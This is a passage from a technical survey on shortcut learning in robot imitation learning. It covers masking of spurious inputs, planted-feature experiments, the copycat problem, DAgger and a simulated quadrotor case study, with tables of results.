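An engineer who suspects that an input acts as a shortcut can do several things besides delete it. The errors below are for the linear policy in the reaching task, retrained after each change to the marker's reading.

| Treatment of the marker's reading | Error, marker beside block | Error, marker placed independently |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0.008 | 1.28 |
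| Add a random error of typically 5 cm | 0.034 | 0.075 |
| Report only left or right of centre | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| Swap in another episode's reading for half the training samples | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| Remove it | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Reducing the marker's reading to left or right removes most of both its benefit and its risk. Replacing the reading with ones from other episodes has the same effect on the regression as moving the real marker, and takes none of the operator's time. This is safe here because the operator ignores the marker. Replacing the block's reading in the same way would pair the operator's movements with the wrong block positions.

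Blanking out an input at random works less well against shortcuts than swapping. If the software replaces a missing reading with a fixed value, a neural network can recognise that value, learn a separate rule for those cases, and keep using the shortcut whenever the reading is present. Blanking does make the network learn to act without the reading, which may explain the gains in *SLA*.

This is harder with a camera image, where the marker is a patch of pixels. An engineer can crop the image or paint over the marker, but has to know which patch to remove. An algorithm can search for the right subset of inputs, but it needs trial rollouts or an expert to question. The alternative is to ask people during data collection which inputs matter.

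### Having people point out what matters

Eye tracking needs the least effort from the expert. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while playing Atari games and driving in a simulator. They combined the gaze points from each frame with those from slightly earlier and later frames to make a soft mask over the image. The mask is used only during training, so the trained policy doesn't need an eye tracker. An extra loss penalises differences between the mask and a map of where the network responds most strongly.

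Across 15 games, the average score was 13.0% above that of ordinary behaviour cloning, and 27.1% above it when the researchers printed the player's previous action on the screen as a deliberate distraction. In the driving simulator, the improvement was about 8% on both familiar and new routes. Collecting the Atari data took 1,160 minutes of play in front of an eye tracker, although in two games the method still did reasonably well with gaze data for only a fifth of the recordings. Banayeeanzade and colleagues expect gaze to be harder to record around real robots, and they didn't design the method for shortcuts that arise over time. Gaze would also help little with our marker, because the blurred spot representing a person's gaze at the block also covers a marker 1 cm away.

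Dai and colleagues have the expert indicate more explicitly which objects matter. The expert sticks small printed tags on these objects before demonstrating, and names relevant objects aloud while steering the robot. A segmentation model finds the named objects in the images, and the software blacks out everything else. The policy learns from these masked images, and part of its internal representation has to reproduce the tags' positions. A second network then learns to extract the same representation from complete images, so the robot needs neither tags nor speech when it works alone. The software also paints the tags out of the training images, because they could become a shortcut themselves.

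In one study, ten participants each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They recorded about nine demonstrations with tags and speech, or about eleven without. Each method learned from seven minutes of the pooled data. The policy taught with tags and speech brought the cup to the machine in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for ordinary behaviour cloning. Attaching the tags took less than 15 seconds. Eight of the ten participants had dealt with robots before, so complete beginners may find it harder to tell which objects matter.

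In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), people first mark the relevant regions in a large collection of robot videos, and a small network learns to predict masks of these regions from an image and an instruction. During fine-tuning of a robot policy, an extra loss pulls the policy's attention towards the predicted mask. This often conflicts with learning the actions, so the software removes the part of the attention update that would interfere with that learning. The mask network isn't needed after training.

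On eight simulated tasks, this raised π0.5's average success among unfamiliar objects from 41% to 71%. On five real tasks, with 30 trials each, it rose from 27% to 53%, and success in familiar scenes improved too. Most of these tests added new clutter, which is a weaker test for shortcuts than moving an object that had always accompanied the target. Dai and colleagues ran the stronger test in one task, where a yellow cup stood behind the button in every demonstration but not in every trial. Their method still did better than the two alternatives they compared it with. Sun and colleagues name the annotation work as their main limitation and expect failures when the relevant region is hidden or ambiguous.

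All three methods mainly control which parts of an image the policy uses, so they offer little protection against shortcuts in the joint readings or within the relevant part of the image, such as the arm's visible posture.

### Questions to ask of every input

| Question | Answer for the marker in the reaching task |
|---|---|
| Would the expert act differently if only this changed? | No, the operator looks at the block |
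| Does it predict the expert's action in the recordings? | Yes, with a correlation of 0.995 |
| What does it add to the other inputs? | It cuts the typical miss from 2 cm to 0.9 cm |
| Does it replace something the expert knew and the policy doesn't? | Yes, the block's exact position |
| Do the robot's own actions change it? | Only if the arm knocks it over |
| Will it still accompany the right action in use? | Only while somebody keeps placing it beside the block |
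| Could the policy get the same information another way? | Yes, from any camera that sees the marker |
| What should the engineer do? | Delete its position, improve the block sensor, and place the marker at random if a camera can see it |

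## Experiments that add a spurious feature on purpose

With a real dataset, an engineer rarely knows everything the expert responded to, so a failed rollout could come from a shortcut, too little data or a badly tuned network. Researchers can separate these causes by adding a spurious feature to a task that a policy already performs well. They know exactly how the feature got there, and if the policy then fails and nothing else has changed, the added feature caused the failure.

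### Setting up the comparison

1. Pick a task that behaviour cloning already solves with the available demonstrations.
2. Use a competent expert with a known set of causal features, such as a trained controller with a fixed list of inputs.
3. Add one input that the expert ignores, and choose how strongly it correlates with the expert's action.
4. Make a control version in which that input contains only random noise.
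5. Train identical networks on the same demonstrations in both versions, with several random seeds.
6. Let each policy control the robot, and compare how well it does the task.

In the reaching task, the control would replace the marker's position with a random number that has the same spread. The regression would give this number no weight, and the error would be 0.038 wherever the marker was. Deleting the input instead would give the two neural networks different sizes, and it wouldn't test whether a meaningless extra input does harm by itself.

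The marker stays beside the block until the experimenter moves it, and the measured harm depends on where it goes. These are the results for the linear policy that uses both inputs:

| Marker's position in the test | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the block | 0.008 | 0.9 cm |
| Always at the centre of the table | 0.64 | 8 cm |
| Independent of the block | 1.28 | 11 cm |
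| As far from the centre as the block, on the opposite side | 2.55 | 16 cm |

*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour cloning on a simulated point-like robot that had to move to one of two goals. The robot's irrelevant inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with the coordinates of the correct goal during training and none during testing. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the robot finished an average of 7.0 units from the goal using a plain network and 5.2 using a diffusion policy. Penalising policies that ignored an input in some states but responded to it in similar ones reduced these distances to 3.2 and 2.7. However, the plain network had too few demonstrations to solve the task even when the irrelevant inputs were pure noise, so the shortcut caused only part of its 7.0-unit error, and how much is unclear.

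They created the correlation by averaging a goal coordinate with an independent random number, which changed the spread of the irrelevant inputs as well as their correlation. A correlation of 0.9 takes weights of about 0.67 and 0.33, and the resulting average has only three quarters of the original spread. Weights of 0.9 and 0.44 would have given the same correlation and kept the spread constant.

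### Adding the previous action

de Haan and colleagues carried out the founding experiment in 2019. The brake light was only their illustration, and in the experiment itself the expert's previous action takes its place. Like the light, it results from what the expert has just done, and it predicts the next action because experts often continue what they are doing.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" (de Haan et al., 2019) used five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In Hopper, a one-legged robot must hop forward. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were controllers trained by reinforcement learning. For MountainCar and Hopper, the researchers added the previous action to the observation vector, and in the control they filled the same entry with random noise. For the Atari games, they printed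 a number showing the previous action in the corner of the screen, and the control used the original images. The Atari control is slightly weaker, because it doesn't show whether a meaningless number would also have made the network perform worse.

The policies with and without the previous action as an input used the same network architecture and learned from the same demonstrations. Both had close to zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the policies without the previous action approached the expert's performance. The policies with it either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or failed completely. In Pong, adding the previous action reduced the held-out loss but also reduced the game score.

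*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) repeated the Atari experiment on 20 games. Printing past actions on the screen reduced the performance of behaviour cloning by an average of 47.8%. The drop was 34.0% for policies that also learned from where the human players had looked.

It might seem that a careful statistical analysis of the demonstrations could reveal which inputs the expert used. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar by measuring how many bits of information each input gives about the expert's action:

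| Input | Information about the action | Information added once the previous state and action are known |
|---|---|---|
| First causal feature | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Second causal feature | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Previous action | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

By the first measure, the previous action looks more important than one of the two true causes. By the second, which standard methods for discovering causes rely on, none of the three inputs appears to matter. The car's physics is deterministic, so the previous state and action already determine its current position and velocity, and observing them adds almost nothing. De Haan and colleagues therefore concluded that the learner needs more than the recordings and must either act in the environment or ask the expert.

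### Searching for the right inputs

Their remedy begins by training one network that can work with any subset of the inputs. A mask $G$ is a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each input, and an input with a zero is hidden. The policy for a given mask is

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big)$$

where $X$ is the observation vector and $\odot$ multiplies it by the mask entry by entry. The network $f$ also receives the mask itself, so it can tell a hidden reading from a reading of zero. During training, the software draws masks at random, with every mask equally likely. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ masks, which is 8 for MountainCar's three inputs and 16,384 for Hopper's 14.

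The next stage looks for the mask that works best when the policy is in control:

1. Give each input a score, starting at zero.
2. Draw a mask in which inputs with higher scores are more likely to be visible.
3. Run the policy with this mask for one episode and record the total reward.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from the masks tried so far, and use its coefficients as the new scores.
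5. Repeat from the second step, and finally keep the inputs with positive scores.

The regression models the reward as a sum of separate contributions, one from each input. This is a simplification, but it means the search doesn't have to try every mask.

The reaching task has only four masks, so we can work out the result by hand. Each row gives the error of the best linear policy for that mask:

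| Visible inputs | Error, marker beside block | Error, marker placed independently |
|---|---|---|
| Measured block and marker | 0.008 | 1.28 |
| Measured block | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Marker | 0.010 | 1.99 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the marker is placed independently of the block during the search, making the block visible lowers the error by 0.84 on average and making the marker visible raises it by 1.12, so the search correctly keeps only the block. But if the operator keeps leaving the marker beside the block, making either input visible lowers the error by about 0.5, and the search keeps both. Searching by reward therefore removes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails during the search. This condition held in de Haan and colleagues' experiments because the added input showed the policy's own actions once the policy took over.

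If no reward is available, an expert can help choose the mask instead. The software runs the policy with random masks and collects the states it reaches. It then selects the states where the masks lead to the most different actions, and the expert says what to do in each. The best mask is the one whose policy agrees most closely with the expert's answers.

Masking single pixels would be useless for the Atari games, so De Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, each of which should ideally describe one aspect of the scene. They then searched for which of these numbers to keep. To check the result in Pong, they replaced the rejected numbers with random values and reconstructed the image. The ball and paddles stayed the same, while the printed digit changed or became unreadable.

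### What the search costs and where it fails

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by reward found the correct mask and came close to the control's performance within tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy by trial and error until a second network can't tell its behaviour from the expert's. It wasn't misled by the previous action, but it needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. DAgger eventually did well, after hundreds of expert labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The search that queried the expert needed far fewer labels than DAgger, but closed only part of the gap to the control.

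In the Atari games, the search by reward did as well on Pong and UpNDown as a control policy that used the same compressed images, and it improved results on Enduro. Compressing the images lowered performance somewhat even without the printed action. Querying the expert didn't work in any of the three games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward. For example, a policy might agree with the expert on most frames of Pong and still miss the ball.

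The method also assumes that each input describes either something causal or something spurious. To test this assumption, the researchers applied a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, so that each new input mixed causal features with the previous action. After 30 episodes of searching by reward, the final score was −145 with the mixed inputs and −137 with the unmixed ones. After 20 expert queries, the scores were −165 and −140. MountainCar normally deducts one point per time step, so mixing the inputs made the car about 8 steps slower in the first case and 25 in the second.

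The same problem would arise in the reaching task if the policy received the sum and difference of the block and marker readings. No mask could then hide the marker and leave the block visible. The best mask would keep only the sum, giving an error of 0.51 when the marker moves independently, compared with 0.038 for the block reading alone.

### Learning the mask from the start of each episode

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, found a way to choose the mask without using rewards or querying the expert again. Their method relies on the experimenter's usual ability to decide how an episode starts.

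The researchers ran tests on simulated images of two tasks. In CartPole, a cart must move left and right to keep a pole upright, and the researchers added a square that was green or red depending on the previous action. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must reach a target, and the researchers added a red dot whose position indicated the last two motor commands.

The experimenter starts each CartPole episode with the cart and pole in a random state. The pole's starting angle affects both the camera image and the expert's next action. The colour of the square is initially unrelated to the starting angle because the expert hasn't yet reacted to that angle. A few steps later they would be related, because everything in the image would depend on what had happened before.

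The algorithm therefore uses the first image of every episode, which another network has compressed into a few numbers. It keeps a number if some part of the starting state is statistically related to both that number and one of the expert's next few actions. Otherwise it masks the number. Pfrommer and colleagues proved that, given unlimited demonstrations and certain assumptions, the algorithm never masks an input that influences the expert. One assumption is that the expert responds to the same things throughout an episode.

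In both tasks, the resulting policies did much better than ordinary behaviour cloning. On CartPole they came close to policies trained with a white patch over the added feature, but on Reacher a gap remained. The researchers attribute this gap to the compression, which probably didn't separate the red dot cleanly from the rest of the image.

The method needs the true starting state as well as the images, which is easy to get in a simulator and harder with a physical robot. It suits features that result from the expert's actions. It wouldn't remove our marker, because the operator puts it beside the block before the episode starts, so their positions are already correlated in the first image. Placing the marker at random would make the method work, but would also remove the correlation that caused the problem.

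### When the added feature is sometimes useful

A mask hides an input all the time or not at all. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same input can be misleading in one situation and valuable in another. A driver shouldn't brake whenever the car in the next lane does, since that car may be about to turn. But at a pedestrian crossing, its braking may be the only sign of a pedestrian hidden behind it.

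A variant of the MountainCar experiment tested this idea by making the velocity reading noisy in some places. The right action depends on whether the car is moving up or down the slope, and the previous action helps to identify the direction where the velocity reading is noisy. Elsewhere, the previous action is a shortcut, as in the original experiment.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
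| Behaviour cloning with the previous action | −194 |
| Behaviour cloning without it | −170.4 |
| Mask search by reward | −188.3 |
| Previous action used only where it helps | −139.5 |

The mask search often hid the previous action even where the policy needed it. In the successful method, 10% of the training data was labelled to show whether the previous action was useful there. A small model learned to predict these labels for all other states. Where it predicted that the previous action was misleading, the software replaced that action with a random one, both in training and when the policy was running.

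This resembles the cautious rule in the reaching task, which uses the marker only when it lies close to the measured block. But Ghosal and colleagues supplied correct labels, which they had because they had added the noise themselves. With human labels of which road users matter, the same method reduced the error in predicting a self-driving car's path by about 5%, from 0.817 to 0.774. This gain was much smaller than on MountainCar.

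### Practice doesn't always expose the shortcut

Letting a policy practise does not always cure shortcuts, even though GAIL succeeded on Hopper. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on three versions of CartPole by reinforcement learning, with no expert to imitate. The policies received the four readings that describe the cart and pole, plus eight added features that indicated the best action. Average returns were between 416 and 490 out of 500, but fell to between 14 and 23 when noise replaced the added features.

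The policies had acted in the environment throughout training, but the added features stayed accurate during that time, so relying on them never reduced the reward. The proposed remedy gave the policy only the four real readings. Because it couldn't receive the added features, its returns were necessarily almost the same with and without the noise. The researchers specified which features were causal, so the experiment doesn't show that the method could have identified them. In the heavy-pole version, the restricted policy did worse in training conditions, with a return of 346 compared with 490.

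*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) found the same pattern when policies did learn from an expert. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze in the wind. The expert could sense the robot's orientation, while the policy had only a compass that the wind disturbed. In the medium-sized maze, behaviour cloning with the compass failed every trial after the wind changed. Without the compass, it succeeded in 77.9% of trials, compared with 87.6% for the expert. GAIL also failed every trial when it received the compass. In the original wind, GAIL and two other methods that practise in the environment had done about equally well with and without the compass, so testing in training conditions wouldn't have revealed the problem.

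This comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the policies without the compass also received a short history of their other readings. The method for deciding which inputs to exclude also needs a diagram of what causes what in the environment, which the researchers had to supply.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also planted a correlation, using a real robot arm. The arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The demonstrations paired a white background with horizontal pulling. During testing, the policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even if another book lay on top, and that book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of trials, and in 84% after the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations.

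### From planted features to natural ones

These experiments are strong evidence that an extra input can make a policy worse even while improving its predictions on the expert's data. Because the researchers knew which input was spurious, they could also check whether a remedy had removed the right one, which is rarely possible with natural data.

The size of the effect depends on how strong a correlation the experimenter chooses. In the reaching task, for instance, a marker placed less carefully does much less harm when it moves. The fall in CartPole returns from 490 to 14 is therefore weak evidence of how much performance an ordinary robot loses to shortcuts. Similar experiments can also produce different results. Tagor and colleagues gave a simulated humanoid a vibration sensor affected by earth tremors. Its success rate in the medium-sized maze was 5.4% with the sensor and 10.4% without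 it, a much smaller difference than for the four-legged robot.

Planted features are also unusually easy to separate from the rest of the input, because a digit in the corner of a screen has its own pixels and an added entry in a vector has its own position. In a kitchen, the spurious feature might be the way a towel is folded or the angle of the arm, and the same pixels may contain information the policy needs. The mixed inputs in MountainCar suggest that the mask search would do worse in such a scene. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they validated their remedy only in fairly simple synthetic settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) makes the same point, and adds that the remedy has to choose among exponentially many possible masks and needs access to the environment during training.

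Researchers also plant only features they have already thought of. A remedy that removes a printed digit may not remove a shortcut that nobody suspects, so these experiments can't measure how many shortcuts ordinary demonstrations contain. The previous action is easier to study because it is present in natural data whenever a policy receives a history of its observations.

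## Copying the previous action

Past commands, measured velocities and successive camera images all contain information about the expert's last action. That action is usually a good guess at the next one, so a policy can learn to copy it. Once the policy controls the robot, the last action is its own, and an error at one step becomes an input at the next.

### A rule that fits the demonstrations and never moves

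In the logging example, the operator closes a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, $a_t = 0.2\,(x - g_t)$. Each movement leaves four fifths of the distance, so from the second step onwards

$$a_t = 0.8\,a_{t-1}$$

Suppose the observation vector includes the previous command, which is zero at the start of an episode. A policy that outputs 0.8 times the previous command then exactly matches 59 of the 60 actions in every demonstration. It is wrong only at the first step, when it predicts no movement but the operator typically moves 2 cm.

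| Rule | Average squared error on the demonstrations | Result when the gripper starts at rest |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last command | 0.00074 | Never moves |
| Output 0.8 times the last command | 0.00067 | Never moves |
| Move a fifth of the way to the measured block | 0.0016 | Reaches the measured position |

The two copying rules have lower error because they are badly wrong only once per episode, while the sensor's error makes the third rule slightly wrong at every step. The ranking is the same on held-out demonstrations.

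Training can also produce a policy between these extremes. A least-squares fit gives a weight of 0.56 to the last command and 0.29 to the movement computed from the block's measured position. This policy does start moving, but its first movement towards a block 10 cm away is 0.6 cm instead of 2 cm. A neural network could fit the data even better by using the block's measured position on the first step and copying the previous command afterwards. It would reach the block if nothing went wrong, but it wouldn't react if somebody moved the block halfway through.

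Copying also stops the policy from correcting errors. Suppose a fault adds 1 cm to one command. The operator would see that the gripper was farther along and move less afterwards, so the gripper would still end at the block. The copying policy adds 0.8 cm to the next command, 0.64 cm to the one after that, and so on, so the gripper ends up 5 cm off.

Deleting the last command from the observation vector may not help, since two successive gripper positions reveal it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* proposes that copying arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its inputs.

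### Cars that stay stopped

Researchers first noticed the problem in driving. Spencer and colleagues credit Muller and colleagues with noting it for steering in 2006, in work on off-road obstacle avoidance. Later groups saw it in cars that kept braking once they had started.

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. They trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's own navigation system as the expert. The policies received the view from the car and an overhead map of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In one version, the map also showed the car's recent positions. This reduced held-out perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834. But when the policies drove, the average distance between interventions fell from 269 to 145, and collisions per 100 metres rose from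 3.4 to 6.5. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but a second version of the map, with north always at the top, gave the same pattern. The training data already included recoveries from noise that Wang and colleagues injected every 30 seconds, but these evidently weren't enough to prevent the problem.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) described the "inertia problem" in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. A car waiting at a red light is nearly always still waiting in the next frame, so in the recordings low speed predicts no acceleration. Their simulated cars stopped too often and had trouble setting off again. They counted a failure as inertia if, when time ran out, the car had been stationary with no throttle for at least 8 seconds. As they increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours, the share of episodes that failed this way grew,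 and in most conditions the best policies came from 10 hours of data. They attributed this to the extra data mostly repeating the most common situations.

The policy needs the speed reading to judge whether to accelerate or brake, so removing it would not work. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed as well. This encourages that part of the network to pick up visual cues such as free space and traffic lights, so that the policy relies less on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still failed to set off.

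### The copycat problem and an adversarial remedy

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* gave the failure its usual name, the copycat problem. It tested six simulated robots whose policies received joint positions from the current and previous time steps but no velocities. To detect copying, the researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. For all six robots, the cloned policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the network's error on the cloned policy was one-eighth of its error on the expert. A two-legged walker kept one knee extended until it fell, and some policies for a running robot never started moving.

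Their remedy trains three networks together. An encoder $E$ turns the observations into features $e_t$, a decoder $F$ turns the features into an action, and an adversary $D$ tries to work out the previous action from the features. Leaving out one term, the objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\; \ell\big(F(e_t),\,a_t\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\ell\big(D(e_t, a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big)$$

The encoder is trained to help the decoder and hinder the adversary, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The adversary also receives the correct next action $a_t$, because otherwise the encoder would have to remove everything related to the previous action, including much of what the policy needs to choose the next one. Given $a_t$, the features help the adversary mainly when the expert changes action, which is also when copying the previous action fails. The omitted term penalises the total amount of information in the features.

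| Average reward | Hopper | Walker | Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Current and previous observation | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| The same, with dropout on the previous observation | 223 | 283 | 406 |
| The same, with the adversarial remedy | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 1,000 expert queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The remedy raises held-out loss. On the hopper, training with the adversary but without the extra term produced more than ten times the prediction error of ordinary behaviour cloning, but more than twice the reward (683 against 293).

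The method requires the designer to know in advance that the previous action is the spurious feature, and the researchers found no significant improvement when policies learned from images.

### A quadrotor that copied its last command

Lee (2026) reported an unusually complete case in *Aero-VPA*. Lee trained a policy to fly a simulated quadrotor through computer-generated forests. The expert, a planner with an exact map of the trees, searched for a clear path and followed it smoothly. It flew in 200 forests and produced about 5.5 million frames.

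The policy, which had no map, received a colour and depth image from a forward camera, the direction and distance of the next waypoint, and readings of its own motion, including its measured velocity and the last velocity command sent to the flight controller. From these inputs it predicted 16 commands covering the next 0.32 seconds.

On held-out expert frames, the policy's first predicted velocity had a median error of 0.02 m/s. The policy then flew 60 missions, each with three to six waypoints 10 to 40 metres apart, and completed none. It crashed in about half and ran out of time in the rest.

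To find out why, Lee ran a swap test on 5,000 held-out frames. The test replaces one input with the same input from another frame, holding the others fixed, and measures how much the output changes. Swapping the last command changed the policy's output by 0.85 m/s and brought it within 0.31 m/s of the expert's command in the other frame. By comparison, the expert's commands in two frames differed by a median of 1.13 m/s. Swapping the image or the goal changed the output by only 0.01 m/s, so the trees and the destination had almost no effect on the policy's output. This caused very little error on expert data because the last command was typically within 0.02 m/s of the next one.

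Lee then trained a policy that didn't receive the last command, and it copied the measured velocity instead. Swapping the velocity changed its output by 1.17 m/s. This policy also failed all 60 missions, mostly by hitting the ground. The quadrotor's velocity follows its commands closely, so the policy could use velocity in place of the last command.

Lee ran all the experiments in simulation, among motionless vertical trunks and without wind. Lee also trained each version of the policy only once, although Codevilla and colleagues found that two driving policies differing only in random seed could fail in quite different ways. The cloned policies flew in only 12 of the 36 test forests, and those flights took place before Lee fixed a start-up problem. However, the swap test doesn't depend on the flights, and its result is far too large for noise to explain.

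### How DAgger works

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a procedure that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. It collects training data in the situations that the policy itself gets into:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot, alone or taking turns with the expert, and record the observations.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done at each recorded step.
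4. Add these pairs to the training data and train again.
5. Repeat from the second step.

In the reaching task, suppose the policy that outputs 0.8 times its last command controls the gripper for 200 episodes. The gripper never leaves the centre of the table, so the operator labels all 60 steps of each episode with the same command, to move a fifth of the way to the block. The original demonstrations contained one such step per episode. In the combined data, copying the last command is wrong in about half of all pairs. Least squares now gives the last command a weight of 0.06 instead of 0.56, and the movement towards the measured block a weight of 0.93 instead of 0.29. The new policy's first movement towards a block 10 cm away is 1.9 cm, close to the operator's 2 cm.

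DAgger also did well on the six simulated robots. With 1,000 queries, it came close to the expert on several of them, including the walker and the runner (see the table above). The humanoid was much harder, and DAgger's reward stayed far below the expert's even after 500,000 queries.

A planner can answer that many queries, but a person usually can't. Spencer and colleagues point out that a human would have to supply quick, demanding control inputs without seeing them take effect.

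### What DAgger did for the quadrotor

Lee ran three rounds of 201 missions each. The planner labelled every state the policy reached and took over when the quadrotor came too close to a tree, left its path or stopped making progress. With the planner's help, the success rate rose from 74% in the first round to 94% in the third. But the policies were flying only about half to two thirds of the time, so these rates don't measure how well they could fly without the planner.

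Each retrained policy then flew the same 180 test missions without the planner. The changes in the table below are the median effects, in metres per second, of swapping one input on expert frames.

| Training | Last command swapped | Velocity swapped | Image swapped | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0 of 60 |
| Demonstrations only, no last command | – | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0 of 60 |
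| One DAgger round | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 21.1% |
| Two rounds | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 12.8% |
| Three rounds, no last command | – | 1.10 | Not measured | 11.1% |
| Three rounds, no last command or velocity | – | – | 0.43 | 13.3% |
| Three rounds, state dropout | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 15.6% |
| Three rounds, keyframe weighting | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 15.6% |

The first round produced the first successes, and later rounds brought no further gain. Several of the differences between retrained policies could be due to chance. Every third-round policy Lee trained included an additional change, so the table can't separate the effect of a third round from the effects of those changes.

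On expert frames, the policy from the first round copied its last command as much as before. On frames from its own flights, swapping the image changed the output by a median of 0.17 m/s, and by at least 1.41 m/s in a tenth of the frames. It had apparently learned to respond to the trees in some situations. Its error on its own flights was still about 0.5 m/s, and in roughly a quarter of the frames its command pointed more than 45° away from the expert's.

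A separate safety layer with no learned parts helped far more. It stores depth readings for 15 seconds, blocks movement towards nearby obstacles, and turns the quadrotor towards its waypoint and nudges it forward if it stalls. With this layer, the first-round policy completed 52.2% of missions, and its crash rate fell from 72.2% to 22.2%. All six retrained policies gained between 30 and 34 percentage points, including the two that never received the last command. The layer compensates for a bad policy, but there is no sign that it stops the policy from copying its previous action.

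### When asking the expert again is enough

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, which help to explain why DAgger worked so much better in some of these tasks than in others.

In the easy regime, the model can represent the expert's rule exactly, so behaviour cloning works given enough demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues found that ordinary behaviour cloning came close to the expert on most of seven common simulated benchmarks, with 25 demonstrations for each. They conclude that such benchmarks are too easy to reveal the failures people see on real robots.

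In the middle regime, which Spencer and colleagues call Goldilocks, the model can't match the expert exactly, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state that the policy will reach. Instead of asking the expert further questions, the engineer can run the policy in simulation, estimate how many times more often it visits each state than the expert did, and weight the expert's recordings from that state by that ratio. In the reaching task, the copying policy spends all 60 steps at rest, while the operator spends only one. The first step of each demonstration would therefore count 60 times as much, which has nearly the same effect as the DAgger round but takes none of the operator's time. Spencer and colleagues prove error bounds for this approach, but their benchmarks were too easy to need it, so they had little opportunity to show an improvement in practice.

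In the hard regime, the model can't match the expert and the policy reaches states that the expert never visits. Only further questions to the expert can help there. DAgger's guarantee has the form

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the total cost of an episode, $T$ is its length, $\epsilon$ is the policy's error rate on the states it reaches itself, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The total error grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. But the guarantee is useful only if $\epsilon$ and $u$ are small.

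For the quadrotor, $u$ is large because one wrong command near a tree can end the mission. The error on the policy's own states also stayed at about 0.5 m/s from round to round, probably in part because the expert planner had information that the policy lacked. The quadrotor was heading outside its camera's 73° field of view, or toward a point with an invalid depth reading, in only 3.7% of frames from the expert's own flights but 34% of frames from the first-round policy's flights. In those frames, the planner could use its map to choose a command, but the policy's current image didn't contain the information it needed to do the same.

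By contrast, the policies for the six simulated robots could work out velocities from two successive joint positions, even though they lacked velocity readings. DAgger therefore helps much more when a policy has the right information but doesn't use it than when the information is missing.

### Hiding, reweighting and predicting further ahead

Dropout of past motion, introduced in 2018 by the driving system ChauffeurNet, hides the motion history in a random share of training examples. It lowered the reward of all three robots in the table above. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* suggests that dropout suits cases where the spurious feature is a single input, whereas in these robots the previous action was spread across many joint readings. The quadrotor's last command was a separate input, and Lee replaced it and the velocity with their average values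 in half of the training frames. The policy still copied its last command almost as strongly as before, presumably by keeping the shortcut for the other half.

Keyframe weighting gives more weight to frames where the expert changes its action. Lee's weights rose from 1, where the next command equalled the last one, to 10, where the two differed by 0.9 m/s or more. This didn't reduce the copying either. The expert flew so smoothly that large changes were presumably rare, and a weight of 10 may have been too small to matter.

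A policy can also predict the residual, meaning the change from its last command, instead of the command itself. This alone does not help a linear policy that also receives the last command. In the reaching task, least squares would find an equivalent policy, and the gripper would start just as slowly. For a neural network, the new target may change which rule it learns first, but it also makes the copying rule even easier to represent, because the network can repeat the last command by outputting zero. The approach needs another measure that makes the network predict the change from the scene.

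Predicting a chunk of several actions makes copying the previous action less accurate if the expert's action changes within the chunk. The quadrotor's 0.32-second chunks didn't prevent copying, and an expert flying smoothly hardly changes its velocity in that time. With longer chunks, the robot reacts later when something moves, because it carries out more actions before its next observation.

### When the policy needs its past

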